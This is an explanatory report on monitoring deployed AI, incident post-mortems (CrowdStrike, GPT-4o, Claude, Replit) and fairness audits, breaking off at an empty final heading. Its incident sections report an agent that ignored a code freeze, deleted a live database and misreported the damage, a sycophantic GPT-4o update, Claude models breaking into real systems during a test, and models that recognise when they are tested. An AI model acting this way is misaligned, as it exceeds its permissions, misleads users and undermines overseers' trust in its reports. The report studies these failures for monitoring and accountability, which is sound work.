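### When a useful warning looks wrong

Even prompt and accurate data on patient outcomes can mislead if the model's predictions affect those outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A doctor sees a high predicted risk and gives fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure never drops. Anyone who later compares the predictions with the outcomes will conclude that the model overestimated the risk, although its warning kept the patient safe.

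On the ward, it could work like this:

1. The model gives 100 patients a risk of 40%, which is correct if nobody intervenes. The alarm level is 30%, so an alarm sounds for all of them.
2. Nurses treat them early, which prevents half of the expected cases. Only 20 patients get worse.
3. The hospital's records now show that patients with these readings get worse 20% of the time. The data scientists refit the model to those records, and it learns to predict 20%.
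4. The next 100 such patients set off no alarm and get no early treatment, so 40 of them get worse.

If the data scientists refit the model again on only the latest records, the prediction goes back up to 40%, the alarms return and the cycle repeats. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updating a model on records like these can remove useful signals from it. Automatic retraining makes this more likely, because the model may learn from the records before anyone looks at them.

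Predictions can also make themselves come true. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* raises the possibility that a prognosis will change a patient's treatment in a way that reinforces the prognosis. If doctors treat a patient less aggressively because a model predicts death, and the patient dies, the prediction will look correct in the records.

The mechanism is much better understood than the size of its effect. *Open questions and research gaps* calls for methods that can tell a real change in the patients from one the model caused. In tests of Epic's second sepsis model, sepsis rates stayed about the same after its alerts went live. This suggests that the alerts did not prevent a large share of cases, unless they also led doctors to diagnose cases they would otherwise have missed.

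A hospital could measure the effect of alarms by withholding them for a random group of patients, but doctors may refuse to hide a warning they believe in. Recording who received treatment, and when, would help without the risk of withholding alarms. These records would not be enough to determine the effect, because doctors choose whom to treat for reasons the records may not contain.

The points program has the same feedback loop, since its alarms also lead to treatment. But its rules stay the same until somebody decides to change them, and that person may know why the alarms seem wrong. Written rules are also easier to change when medical practice changes suddenly. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives the example of a new drug safety alert. Programmers can add it to a rule-based system by hand, whereas a learned model needs examples of the new practice, which don't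 exist yet.

Frequent updates do not always fix drift either. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a model gradually gets worse if developers seldom update it, but can become unstable and lose what it had learned if they update it too often.

### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March 2026 as report AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025. One workshop was for experts from federal agencies, one for invited experts from universities, companies and civil society, and a larger one for members of NIST's AI Consortium. The report divides monitoring into six categories and lists obstacles to each.

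| Category | Question | Examples of obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Missing ground truth; drift that is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Little knowledge of who uses it, and how |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Models that may behave deceptively |
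| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Rules that keep changing and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people widely? | No settled measures of benefit; harms spread thinly over thousands of people |

Other obstacles affect every category. The most basic is a lack of trusted standards. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The report also mentions high costs, a shortage of qualified staff, and software that changes faster than anyone can document it. Companies also have little incentive to publish their failures.

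Information about a single system is often split between organisations. The company that provides a language model may not know what a clinic uses it for, and the clinic can't see what data the company trained it on. If the system starts to fail, each has only part of the evidence. Some employees also use AI services through personal accounts, so their employer may not know which systems to monitor.

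User feedback can also be biased. A participant warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. A clinic that relied on these surveys could get the same number of complaints whether the agent had failed 2% of patients or 10%, depending on how many unhappy patients replied.

The workshops show what practitioners worry about, but not how many organisations face each obstacle. The report gives no such estimate, NIST chose the participants for two of the three workshops, and its staff took notes instead of recording the discussions. Many of the obstacles, such as scattered logs, slow approvals and too few experts, would also be familiar to people who run conventional software. Rao and colleagues point out that programmers were building automated monitoring into conventional software by 2008. They think tools from that tradition are useful but can take only a small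 part of the measurements that advanced AI systems need.

They also want monitoring to supplement tests before release, because those tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Some frontier models now recognise when they are being tested (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*), which weakens the evidence developers can gather before release. However, all six models in this OpenAI study did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so models do not always behave better in tests.

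### How well do monitoring tools work?

The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues is more systematic. Their searches found 6,860 separate items. After screening these and following up citations, they kept 94, of which 37 were academic publications. The other 57 included preprints and 39 websites for monitoring products.

Of the 94 sources, 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Naveed and colleagues checked what evidence each one gave that it worked:

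| Evidence | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Tests on stored data or in controlled settings | 24 |
| Evaluation in live operation | 9 |

The review found less live evidence than might be expected, given that it covered only methods that practitioners had developed or used. The evidence is weakest for generative AI. Of the 50 sources that covered it, 33 were product websites, which tend to advertise how many customers a tool has without reporting how many failures it catches. One vendor claims that its customers resolve incidents 20–30% faster, but gives no formal evaluation to support the figure. The tools may work, but a hospital choosing between them has little evidence to judge them by.

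Most of the tools also watch only part of a system. The review distinguishes five layers: the preparation of data, the model, an agent's sequence of actions, the computers that run the system, and the application in which people use the results. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four. Expecting all five is slightly harsh, because the ward model is not an agent and so has only four layers. Still, a tool that watches only the model could show that alarms had halved, but not why. The cause might be the blank oxygen field, the new pulse sensors or a faulty refit.

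Finding the cause of a failure was the most frequently reported difficulty, in 31 sources, and few of the tools helped much with it. People still do most of the investigating, although software handles most of the detection and alerting. Thirty sources reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills. Gap's clothing-size model, for example, stayed broken for three and a half years because nobody owned it, and a drift alert would not have helped unless someone was responsible for acting on it.

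Alerts can also be too frequent. Suppose the hospital monitors 80 inputs and runs a daily test on each, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. The engineers will get four false alarms a day on average, and they may start to ignore alerts as nurses do. If the hospital lowers the chance of a false alarm to one in 1,000, the engineers will get one every 12 or 13 days on average, but the tests will take longer to detect a real fault.

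Naveed and colleagues suggest testing monitors by introducing faults on purpose. The hospital could blank out the oxygen field in a copy of its system, then record whether the monitor detected the fault, how long it took and whether it identified the right form. This wouldn't show how the monitor would handle a fault nobody had imagined, but few buyers have even this much evidence now.

The review has limits. After two trial rounds, two researchers each extracted the data from half the sources, so most sources were classified by only one of them. The number of sources that mention a problem also depends on what people choose to write about, and companies will use their product websites to emphasise the problems they claim to solve. Because every source had to be about monitoring machine learning, the review can't show that conventional software is easier to monitor. It does suggest that teams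 running AI systems have to monitor the quality of predictions as well as nearly everything that teams running conventional software monitor.

### How much to record

Investigators can trace a failure only if the system kept the right records. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends logging inputs, outputs, errors and the state of the system, all timed by the same clock, so that researchers can reconstruct what happened. If a ward patient dies at 4 a.m. and no alarm sounded, the hospital needs to know which readings the model had received by then, because the patient's file may now include blood results that arrived at 5 a.m. It also needs to know which version of the model was running, what the alarm threshold was and whether the paging system was working.

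Reviewing the points program requires most of these records too, but they are easier to use because anyone with the readings and the rules in force that night can recompute the total by hand. Reproducing the ward model's output requires its exact parameters, so the hospital must have kept them. An agent's actions are even harder to reproduce because it may act differently when rerun, and the log may then be the only evidence of what it did.

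Keeping detailed logs also puts users' privacy at risk. A log can contain a patient's whole conversation with a booking agent, including the reason for the appointment. Removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of an agent's actions can sometimes identify the person who used it. NIST's report notes that organisations may be unable to share logs legally without consent, or may have promised their customers not to. An outside investigator could therefore be refused the records that would explain an accident.

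Storing the logs and having people or models read them also costs money. Naveed and colleagues found several ways to reduce this cost, including using smaller models as judges and reading only a sample of the logs. Sampling works for estimating error rates, but not for investigating a single case. If the clinic keeps 5% of its logs, there is a 95% chance that it has none for the patient whose appointment disappeared.

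Organisations could instead keep every log for a short time and then delete those that nobody needs. This protects privacy better than keeping everything, and it works well for failures that people notice quickly but badly for those that take months to discover. A clinic that deletes its logs after 30 days will have nothing to examine if a patient discovers six months later that the agent cancelled a cancer check-up. Where the law sets a minimum period for keeping logs, organisations may still need to keep some of them for longer.

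## Incident reports: how failures passed the checks

After a serious failure, a company may review its logs and publish a post-mortem, an account of what happened. A good post-mortem also explains which checks the company had run and why they missed the fault. OpenAI, Anthropic and Replit had well-documented failures in 2025. A 2024 failure in conventional software is a useful comparison.

### CrowdStrike: 21 fields and 20 values

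On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that left more than 8 million Windows computers crashing and restarting in a loop, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, watches computers for signs of attack. It includes learned models, but the fault lay elsewhere, in hand-written code and a file of matching rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the sequence:

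1. In February, the company introduced a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 fields to compare, but the code that applied the rules supplied only 20 values.
2. In the tests, and in the first rules that customers received, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything. The missing value therefore made no difference.
3. In July, a new rule required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checks new rules assumed that 21 values would be available, so it approved the rule.
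4. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a 21st value and went past the end of the list in memory. This part of Falcon runs inside the core of Windows, so Windows crashed too.

CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule by hand, with 12 automated cases and with a stress test, and several earlier rules had worked on customers' machines, but all of these checks left the same condition untested.

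Once engineers had found the mismatch, they could specify exactly how to fix it. They wrote a check that compares the two numbers whenever anyone builds the software, and used it to confirm that no other type of rule had the fault. Another check stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. New tests put a specific value in every field, and CrowdStrike now releases new rules to a small group of machines before the rest. The company could also identify which computers were at risk. *Technical Details on Today's Outage* explains that computers running macOS or Linux never use the faulty file.

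### GPT-4o: an update that trial users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it also supported delusions.

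OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives a fuller account. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had checked the update with tests on stored questions, hands-on trials by experts, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. Results on the stored questions generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk.

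The cause is less certain than the cause of CrowdStrike's failure. The update combined several changes, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had held back sycophancy.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.12. The honest answer still scores 0.18 higher after any one change, but the flattering answer scores 0.06 higher after all three. This is a form of the entanglement that Google's engineers described in 2015, and testing each change separately would miss it. OpenAI did not publish how much each change contributed.

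OpenAI also judges its user trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, so the trial was likely to favour the same fault that the training had encouraged.

OpenAI restored the old version, which removed the immediate problem. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good. These changes are sensible, but they cannot rule out a recurrence as firmly as a check that two numbers match, because a sycophancy test covers only the situations its designers thought of, and the next unwanted trait may be one that nobody measures.

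### Claude: three ordinary bugs that looked like chance

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to one model, rising to 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
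| Wrong server settings | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | 2 September |
| A bug in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips | 25–26 August | The most probable next piece of text sometimes went missing | 4 and 12 September |

The compiler bug had the longest history. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable next piece of text sometimes disappeared, and added a workaround. They removed it the following August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its appearance could also depend on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on, and the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

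Conventional software can have all three faults. Here they silently made answers somewhat worse, and at first Anthropic could not tell the resulting complaints from the ones it normally receives. It did not open an investigation until late August.

Anthropic's testing included benchmarks, spot checks and releases to small groups. The benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company shared requests among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but nobody immediately connected them with the change.

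Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty settings and replaced the approximate method of finding the most probable text with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient. Engineers never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but they withdrew the change from that model as a precaution because the bug might have affected it. The company also developed more sensitive tests and planned to run them continuously on its live systems.

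### When development or testing touches real systems

In the Replit incident mentioned earlier, the agent was helping Jason Lemkin build an app. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. By SaaStr's account, Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. After nine days of work, the agent got empty results from a database query and ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

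The instructions were the only safeguard. Replit's platform used one database for both development and live use, which Lemkin had not realised. Any program or careless programmer with the same access could have done the same damage. Restrictions that other teams place on their agents, such as read-only access or a separate copy of the data, would have prevented it.

The agent also misreported the damage. It told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although the project was nine days old. Investigators should therefore not treat an agent's explanation of its own failure as a reliable record.

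Replit soon announced that it would separate development databases from live ones and keep the agent out of the live ones by default. It also gave the agent access to the documentation, made restoring data easier and planned a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. NDTV reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a post-mortem.

An engineer can verify the separation by trying to open a live database with the agent's access rights. Verifying that the agent will obey a freeze is much harder, because it might obey on one run and not on the next. According to SaaStr's account, the new planning mode would not truly enforce a freeze either.

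Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises, built by an outside partner, in which the instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. After a misunderstanding between the two companies, a configuration mistake left the connection open, and in six runs models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic discovered this in July 2026, when it searched 141,006 past runs after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed. The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. Developers run such tests without some of the usual safeguards, to measure what a model can do, so if the isolation fails, outside systems are exposed to a less restricted model than customers get. In *Improving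 our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment as its one layer of defence. It now requires a check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, explicit limits in the instructions, and live monitoring that can stop a run.

### What staged release can contain

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and extends it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. A rollback returns everyone to the previous version. Google's 2017 checklist for machine-learning teams included both practices, which are just as common in conventional software.

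A staged rollout would probably have contained the CrowdStrike failure. If the company had first sent the rule to 1% of the 8 million machines, about 80,000 would have crashed. That would still have been a serious incident, but the crashes would have been obvious, and the other 99% of machines could have kept working.

A trial is much less effective at catching a fault that makes only a few answers worse. Suppose a company tries a new version on 1,000 requests, of which about 100 would normally get a poor answer. A fault that spoils 0.8% of requests would add about seven more, but chance alone often moves the total by nine or more. With 100,000 requests, the fault would add about 720 poor answers, far more than chance could explain, but a person or a program would have to judge the answers. Even then, the trial would miss a fault that grows after release, such as Anthropic's routing error,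 which grew when the company changed another part of the system.

A larger trial of the GPT-4o update might have made matters worse. Users in the small trial liked the update, and a larger group with the same tastes would only have made OpenAI more confident in it.

Rollback was easier for the AI companies. GPT-4o runs on servers that OpenAI controls, so the company could replace it for everyone in about a day. CrowdStrike's update had disabled its customers' own computers, and it took ten days, until 29 July, for about 99% of them to come back online. But rolling back a model cannot undo decisions that users may have made because of it, such as quitting a job because ChatGPT had praised the idea.

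### How different were the AI failures?

| Question | CrowdStrike | GPT-4o | Claude bugs | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could engineers reproduce the fault? | Yes, with the same rule and software version | Probably, as a tendency over many answers | Not reliably for the compiler bug | Uncertain, since the agent may act differently when rerun |
| Did they find a definite cause? | Yes | A likely combination of changes | Yes, though not every model it affected | Yes for the access, no for the agent's decision |
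| Could they verify the fix? | Yes | They could verify the return to the old version, but not that training would avoid the fault in future | Largely, by testing the corrected code | Yes for the access, no for obedience |
| Did staged release contain it? | The company had not staged this kind of update | No, the trial users liked it | No, small-group releases missed it | No, development and live use shared a database |

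The failures that differ most clearly from CrowdStrike's are the two that came from training, GPT-4o's flattery and the Replit agent's disregard for the freeze. Nobody published a cause for either that was as definite as CrowdStrike's mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values, or a repair that could be checked as easily. The shared database and the three Claude bugs had ordinary causes and repairs. For Claude, the learned model mainly made the faults harder to notice.

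In both kinds of software, the company had tested extensively, but not for the problem that occurred. CrowdStrike's tests never put a specific value in the 21st field, and OpenAI's never measured sycophancy.

CrowdStrike is also a convenient example because its fault was unusually easy to explain. Many conventional programs have intermittent bugs, like the compiler bug at Anthropic, that vanish when a programmer looks for them. Compared with such bugs, the AI failures would look less unusual.

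### Who writes the reports, and which failures they miss

Failures are more likely to produce a detailed report if they become public. Users complained widely about GPT-4o, and Lemkin posted about the deleted database on X. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, links its Replit entry to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). A similar deletion at a company whose founder had no audience might never have reached a journalist. Anthropic says it does not usually share as much technical detail as it did about the three Claude bugs. The 2026 incidents are an exception because the company went looking for them, and without that search even some of the victims would not have known about them.

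The companies that write these reports have customers to reassure and sometimes lawsuits to fear. Their reports can still be accurate and include unflattering facts, such as OpenAI's admission that it overruled its own testers. But first versions can leave a lot out. The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's initial statement on GPT-4o "relatively thin" and later welcomed the longer one, comparing it to a good post-mortem of an outage (Willison, 2025).

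Anthropic revised its explanation of the 2026 incidents. In July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models (a harness is the software that runs a test). In September, after a closer analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. It also regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed.

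Independent databases can introduce their own errors. The OECD's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), includes AI-written text stating that the deletion led to permanent data loss, although Lemkin had recovered the data.

Most of these reports, like the registries of agent incidents, leave out how often the system worked, so they cannot show whether AI systems fail more often than conventional ones.

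Totals are rarely available, but Anthropic's first search has one. It found six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate is not the chance that a model with an open connection will attack a real system, because the total covers runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and in many of them it may never have had a reason to use it.

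## Audits: fairness and transparency after release

Unlike most incident reports, an audit can show how often a system worked, because auditors check a whole set of cases whether or not anything has gone wrong. Many audits test whether a system is fair by comparing its results between groups of people, such as men and women. A system can pass one reasonable fairness test and fail another, and within a year it can fail the test it passed, even if nobody has changed the system.

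### Two definitions of fairness that conflict

Suppose the hospital wants its ward model to work equally well for two groups of patients, A and B. It could require equal error rates, meaning that in both groups the model misses the same share of patients who get worse and raises false alarms for the same share of stable patients. Or it could require equal positive predictive value, meaning that an alarm is equally likely to be right in either group.

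Suppose the model has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate in both groups, so its error rates are equal. But 20% of patients in group A get worse, compared with 10% in group B.

| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get worse | 200 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 80 |
| False alarms | 80 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% |

Nurses who notice the difference may start answering group B's alarms more slowly, so patients in group B who really are getting worse will wait longer.

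Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict is unavoidable when base rates differ. Rearranging the formula for positive predictive value gives the false-alarm rate:

$$1 - Sp = \frac{P}{1-P} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times Se$$

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same sensitivity but different base rates, their false-alarm rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as a model that never raises a false alarm. To raise group B's positive predictive value to 67% and still catch 80% of its cases, the hospital would need a false-alarm rate of 4.4% in group B, compared with 10% in group A.

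A dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, prompted this work. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, a score with equal positive predictive value and equal sensitivity for both groups must have a false-alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

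Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores. They set three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% do get worse.
- Patients who get worse have the same average score in both groups.
- Patients who stay stable have the same average score in both groups.

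A score can meet all three fairness conditions only if its predictions are perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Requiring only approximate fairness doesn't help much, because a score that nearly meets all three must also be close to one of those cases.

The proof applies to any method of scoring, including the learned model, the points program and a doctor's own judgement, so the conflict is not specific to AI. But the hospital does have to decide which kind of unfairness it most wants to avoid. Equal sensitivity is probably the better choice on a ward, where a missed patient may die and a false alarm wastes ten minutes.

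### How a pass lapses

Suppose that when the hospital released the model, 15% of patients in each group got worse. With the same error rates, 59% of alarms would have been right in both groups, and the model would have passed on both definitions. Then a nursing home starts sending its frail residents, mostly from group A, to this hospital, and a new clinic treats many of group B's patients before they need to be admitted. The base rate rises to 20% in group A and falls to 10% in group B, so the positive predictive value rises to 67% in group A and falls to 47% in group B. The model no longer passes on both definitions, although neither it nor its error rates have changed.

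A change in data quality can also make equal error rates unequal. When nurses on the busiest wards stopped filling in the oxygen field, the model raised fewer alarms for patients there. If most of group B's patients are on those wards, the model's sensitivity might fall to 60% for group B and stay at 80% for group A. A drift measure for the whole hospital might barely change if group B is small.

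Both things could happen to the points program. Refitting gives the learned model one more way to fail an audit it previously passed, because each refit can change the error rates of each group, even if it improves the overall score.

### Too few cases, and no record of who is who

Auditors often have too little data to tell whether a small group's error rate has changed. If they check 100 cases from group B and find ten errors, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or about six percentage points, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%. If they also find ten errors in 100 cases from group A, the two groups look identical, but their true rates could still differ by eight points. Auditors would need about 3,500 cases from one group to reduce its margin to one point.

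Sensitivity takes even longer to measure. If 10% of group B get worse, and group B makes up 5% of patients, it takes 20,000 admissions to see 100 of these cases. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would need two years, and by then the data scientists may have refitted the model several times.

The auditors also have to know which group each person belongs to, but a hospital or employer may never have asked about ethnicity, and people may decline to answer. Dataetisk Råd's *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (2026), a statement from Denmark's data ethics council, points out that an algorithm can treat groups differently even without data on anyone's sex, age or ethnicity. An organisation that doesn't collect this information mainly loses the means to check for unequal treatment.

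### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

The best-known audit of a medical algorithm found a problem that a comparison of error rates could have missed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The product predicted each patient's future health-care costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed.

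Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because they have less access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but care for one will cost $8,000 next year and care for the other, who lives far from a clinic, will cost $5,000. An algorithm that uses predicted cost to measure need will rank the second patient as less in need, even if it predicts both costs perfectly. Obermeyer and colleagues found this bias by comparing patients with the same score, among whom the Black patients had more signs of uncontrolled illness. They estimated that correcting it would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

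An auditor who only compared predicted costs with actual costs could have approved this algorithm. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe it as "competently predicting the wrong thing", and argue that an audit which begins after an institution has chosen the objective may certify an unequal policy. That seems right, and it applies to conventional software too, since a hand-written rule that ranked patients by past spending would be just as unfair. COMPAS raises a similar doubt about the objective. Kleinberg and colleagues describe such tools as predicting future arrest, which depends on the police as well as the defendant.

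### Four million job applications

A much larger audit, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, May 2026), studied 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used one supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. Employers typically rejected applicants the model did not recommend.

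The researchers applied the "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidelines. A position shows adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications recommended | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the highest rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
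| Positions with adverse impact | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

No group shows adverse impact when all applications are pooled. But when positions are tested separately, about one in ten shows adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black candidates. Bana, one of the researchers, explained why to Dunham (2026) in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. Suppose a supplier's models recommend 70% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 30% and 50% for finance jobs. If each group applies in equal numbers for both kinds of job, both have an overall rate of 50%, although the finance model clearly fails.

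Testing hundreds of positions produces some failures by chance. When Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants fell from 17.6% to 10.6%.

These models had gone through fairness checks before use. According to the study, pymetrics aims to remove bias from every model it builds, and company-funded outside researchers who inspected seven of the models found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Stanford University (2026) reports that the study's researchers do not yet know why the models are biased. Perhaps the applicants for a given job differed from the people in the data pymetrics used for its checks, but an audit by group can find a gap without showing what caused it.

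The audit also has gaps. About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics collected it. The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. They expect that they undercounted the harm, which is likely, although people who report their race may differ from those who don't. The study compares selection rates but did not examine whether the people the models recommended were good at the job, so it can't show whether error rates or positive predictive values were equal across groups.

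Of the applicants who tried for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. When many employers buy from one supplier, the same people can keep failing for the same reason, which an audit of one employer would have missed.

### Police face searches at two settings

A smaller audit shows how much a result can depend on one setting. British police search a national database of custody photographs for faces that match a picture of an unknown suspect. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind these searches with pictures of 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and about 180,000 reference photographs. The software scores how similar two faces are, and a threshold determines which matches an officer sees.

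| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match, threshold 0.8 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| False match, threshold 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right person found, threshold 0.8 | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Right person found, threshold 0.9 | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% |

The false-match rows cover searches for someone who was not in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, the software found the right person about equally often in every group but returned far more false matches for Asian and Black people. At 0.9, the false matches disappeared, but the groups now differed in how often the software found the right person. An auditor who tested only false matches at 0.9 would have passed the software, and that result would no longer have held if a police force later lowered the threshold.

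At a threshold of 0.8, Black women had the highest rate of false matches, at 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. Only 60 Black women took part, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. At an intermediate threshold of 0.85, the rates were 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people, but the laboratory judged that the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Under one of its published criteria, a system counts as equitable if the differences are not significant. A system can therefore pass more easily if the test is smaller, because a smaller test is less able to detect a difference.

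The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, responded that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Without knowing the size of the test and the threshold, nobody can tell how large a difference the test might have missed.

The scientists concluded that the mix of people in the searches can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm does. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches and white men 4%. When the scientists reweighted the searches to match police arrest figures, the shares changed to 9% and 29%. They did not test how well officers weed out false matches, and the real database, with over 19 million photographs, gives far more chances for a false match than their test did.

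An audit also has to reach someone who will act on it. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for over a year, and that police forces had successfully argued against a measure to address it because the measure produced fewer potential suspects. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner at the ICO, the UK's data regulator, said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office.

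### Explanations, documents and records

Critics of such secrecy usually ask for transparency, but people use the word for several different things.

One is an explanation of a single output. The points program adds up points, so each input's contribution is visible. For a learned model, other software has to estimate those contributions. An explanation can help a nurse notice a wrong reading or a patient challenge a decision. It can't show how often the model is right or whether it treats groups equally, and the estimate may mislead, as the heat maps on chest X-rays did.

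Documentation describes a whole system, including its purpose, the data behind it and its test results. AI developers often publish this as a "model card". A hospital can use one to check what the developer tested and find gaps, such as a lack of tests on teenagers. But each document describes one version. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns developers' model cards into trading cards, has separate entries for GPT-5 and six successors up to GPT-5.6. Suppose a clinic documents its booking agent's error rate with GPT-5.4, and the supplier then moves the service to GPT-5.5. The clinic's document is now out of date, even though the clinic changed nothing. To keep it accurate, the clinic has to record the exact version it tested, learn of each update and run the tests again.

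Records show what a system received and what it did. Investigators need them to reconstruct a single case, and auditors need them to compare groups. Records alone can't show whether an output was right, so somebody has to add the outcomes.

The algorithm that predicted costs shows how explanations, documentation and records differ. An explanation of one patient's score might have pointed to low past spending, which sounds harmless. Documentation could have stated that the algorithm predicted cost, which might have worried a careful reader. Only records of many patients' scores, combined with data on their health, could show how much sicker the Black patients were.

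### What AI companies disclose

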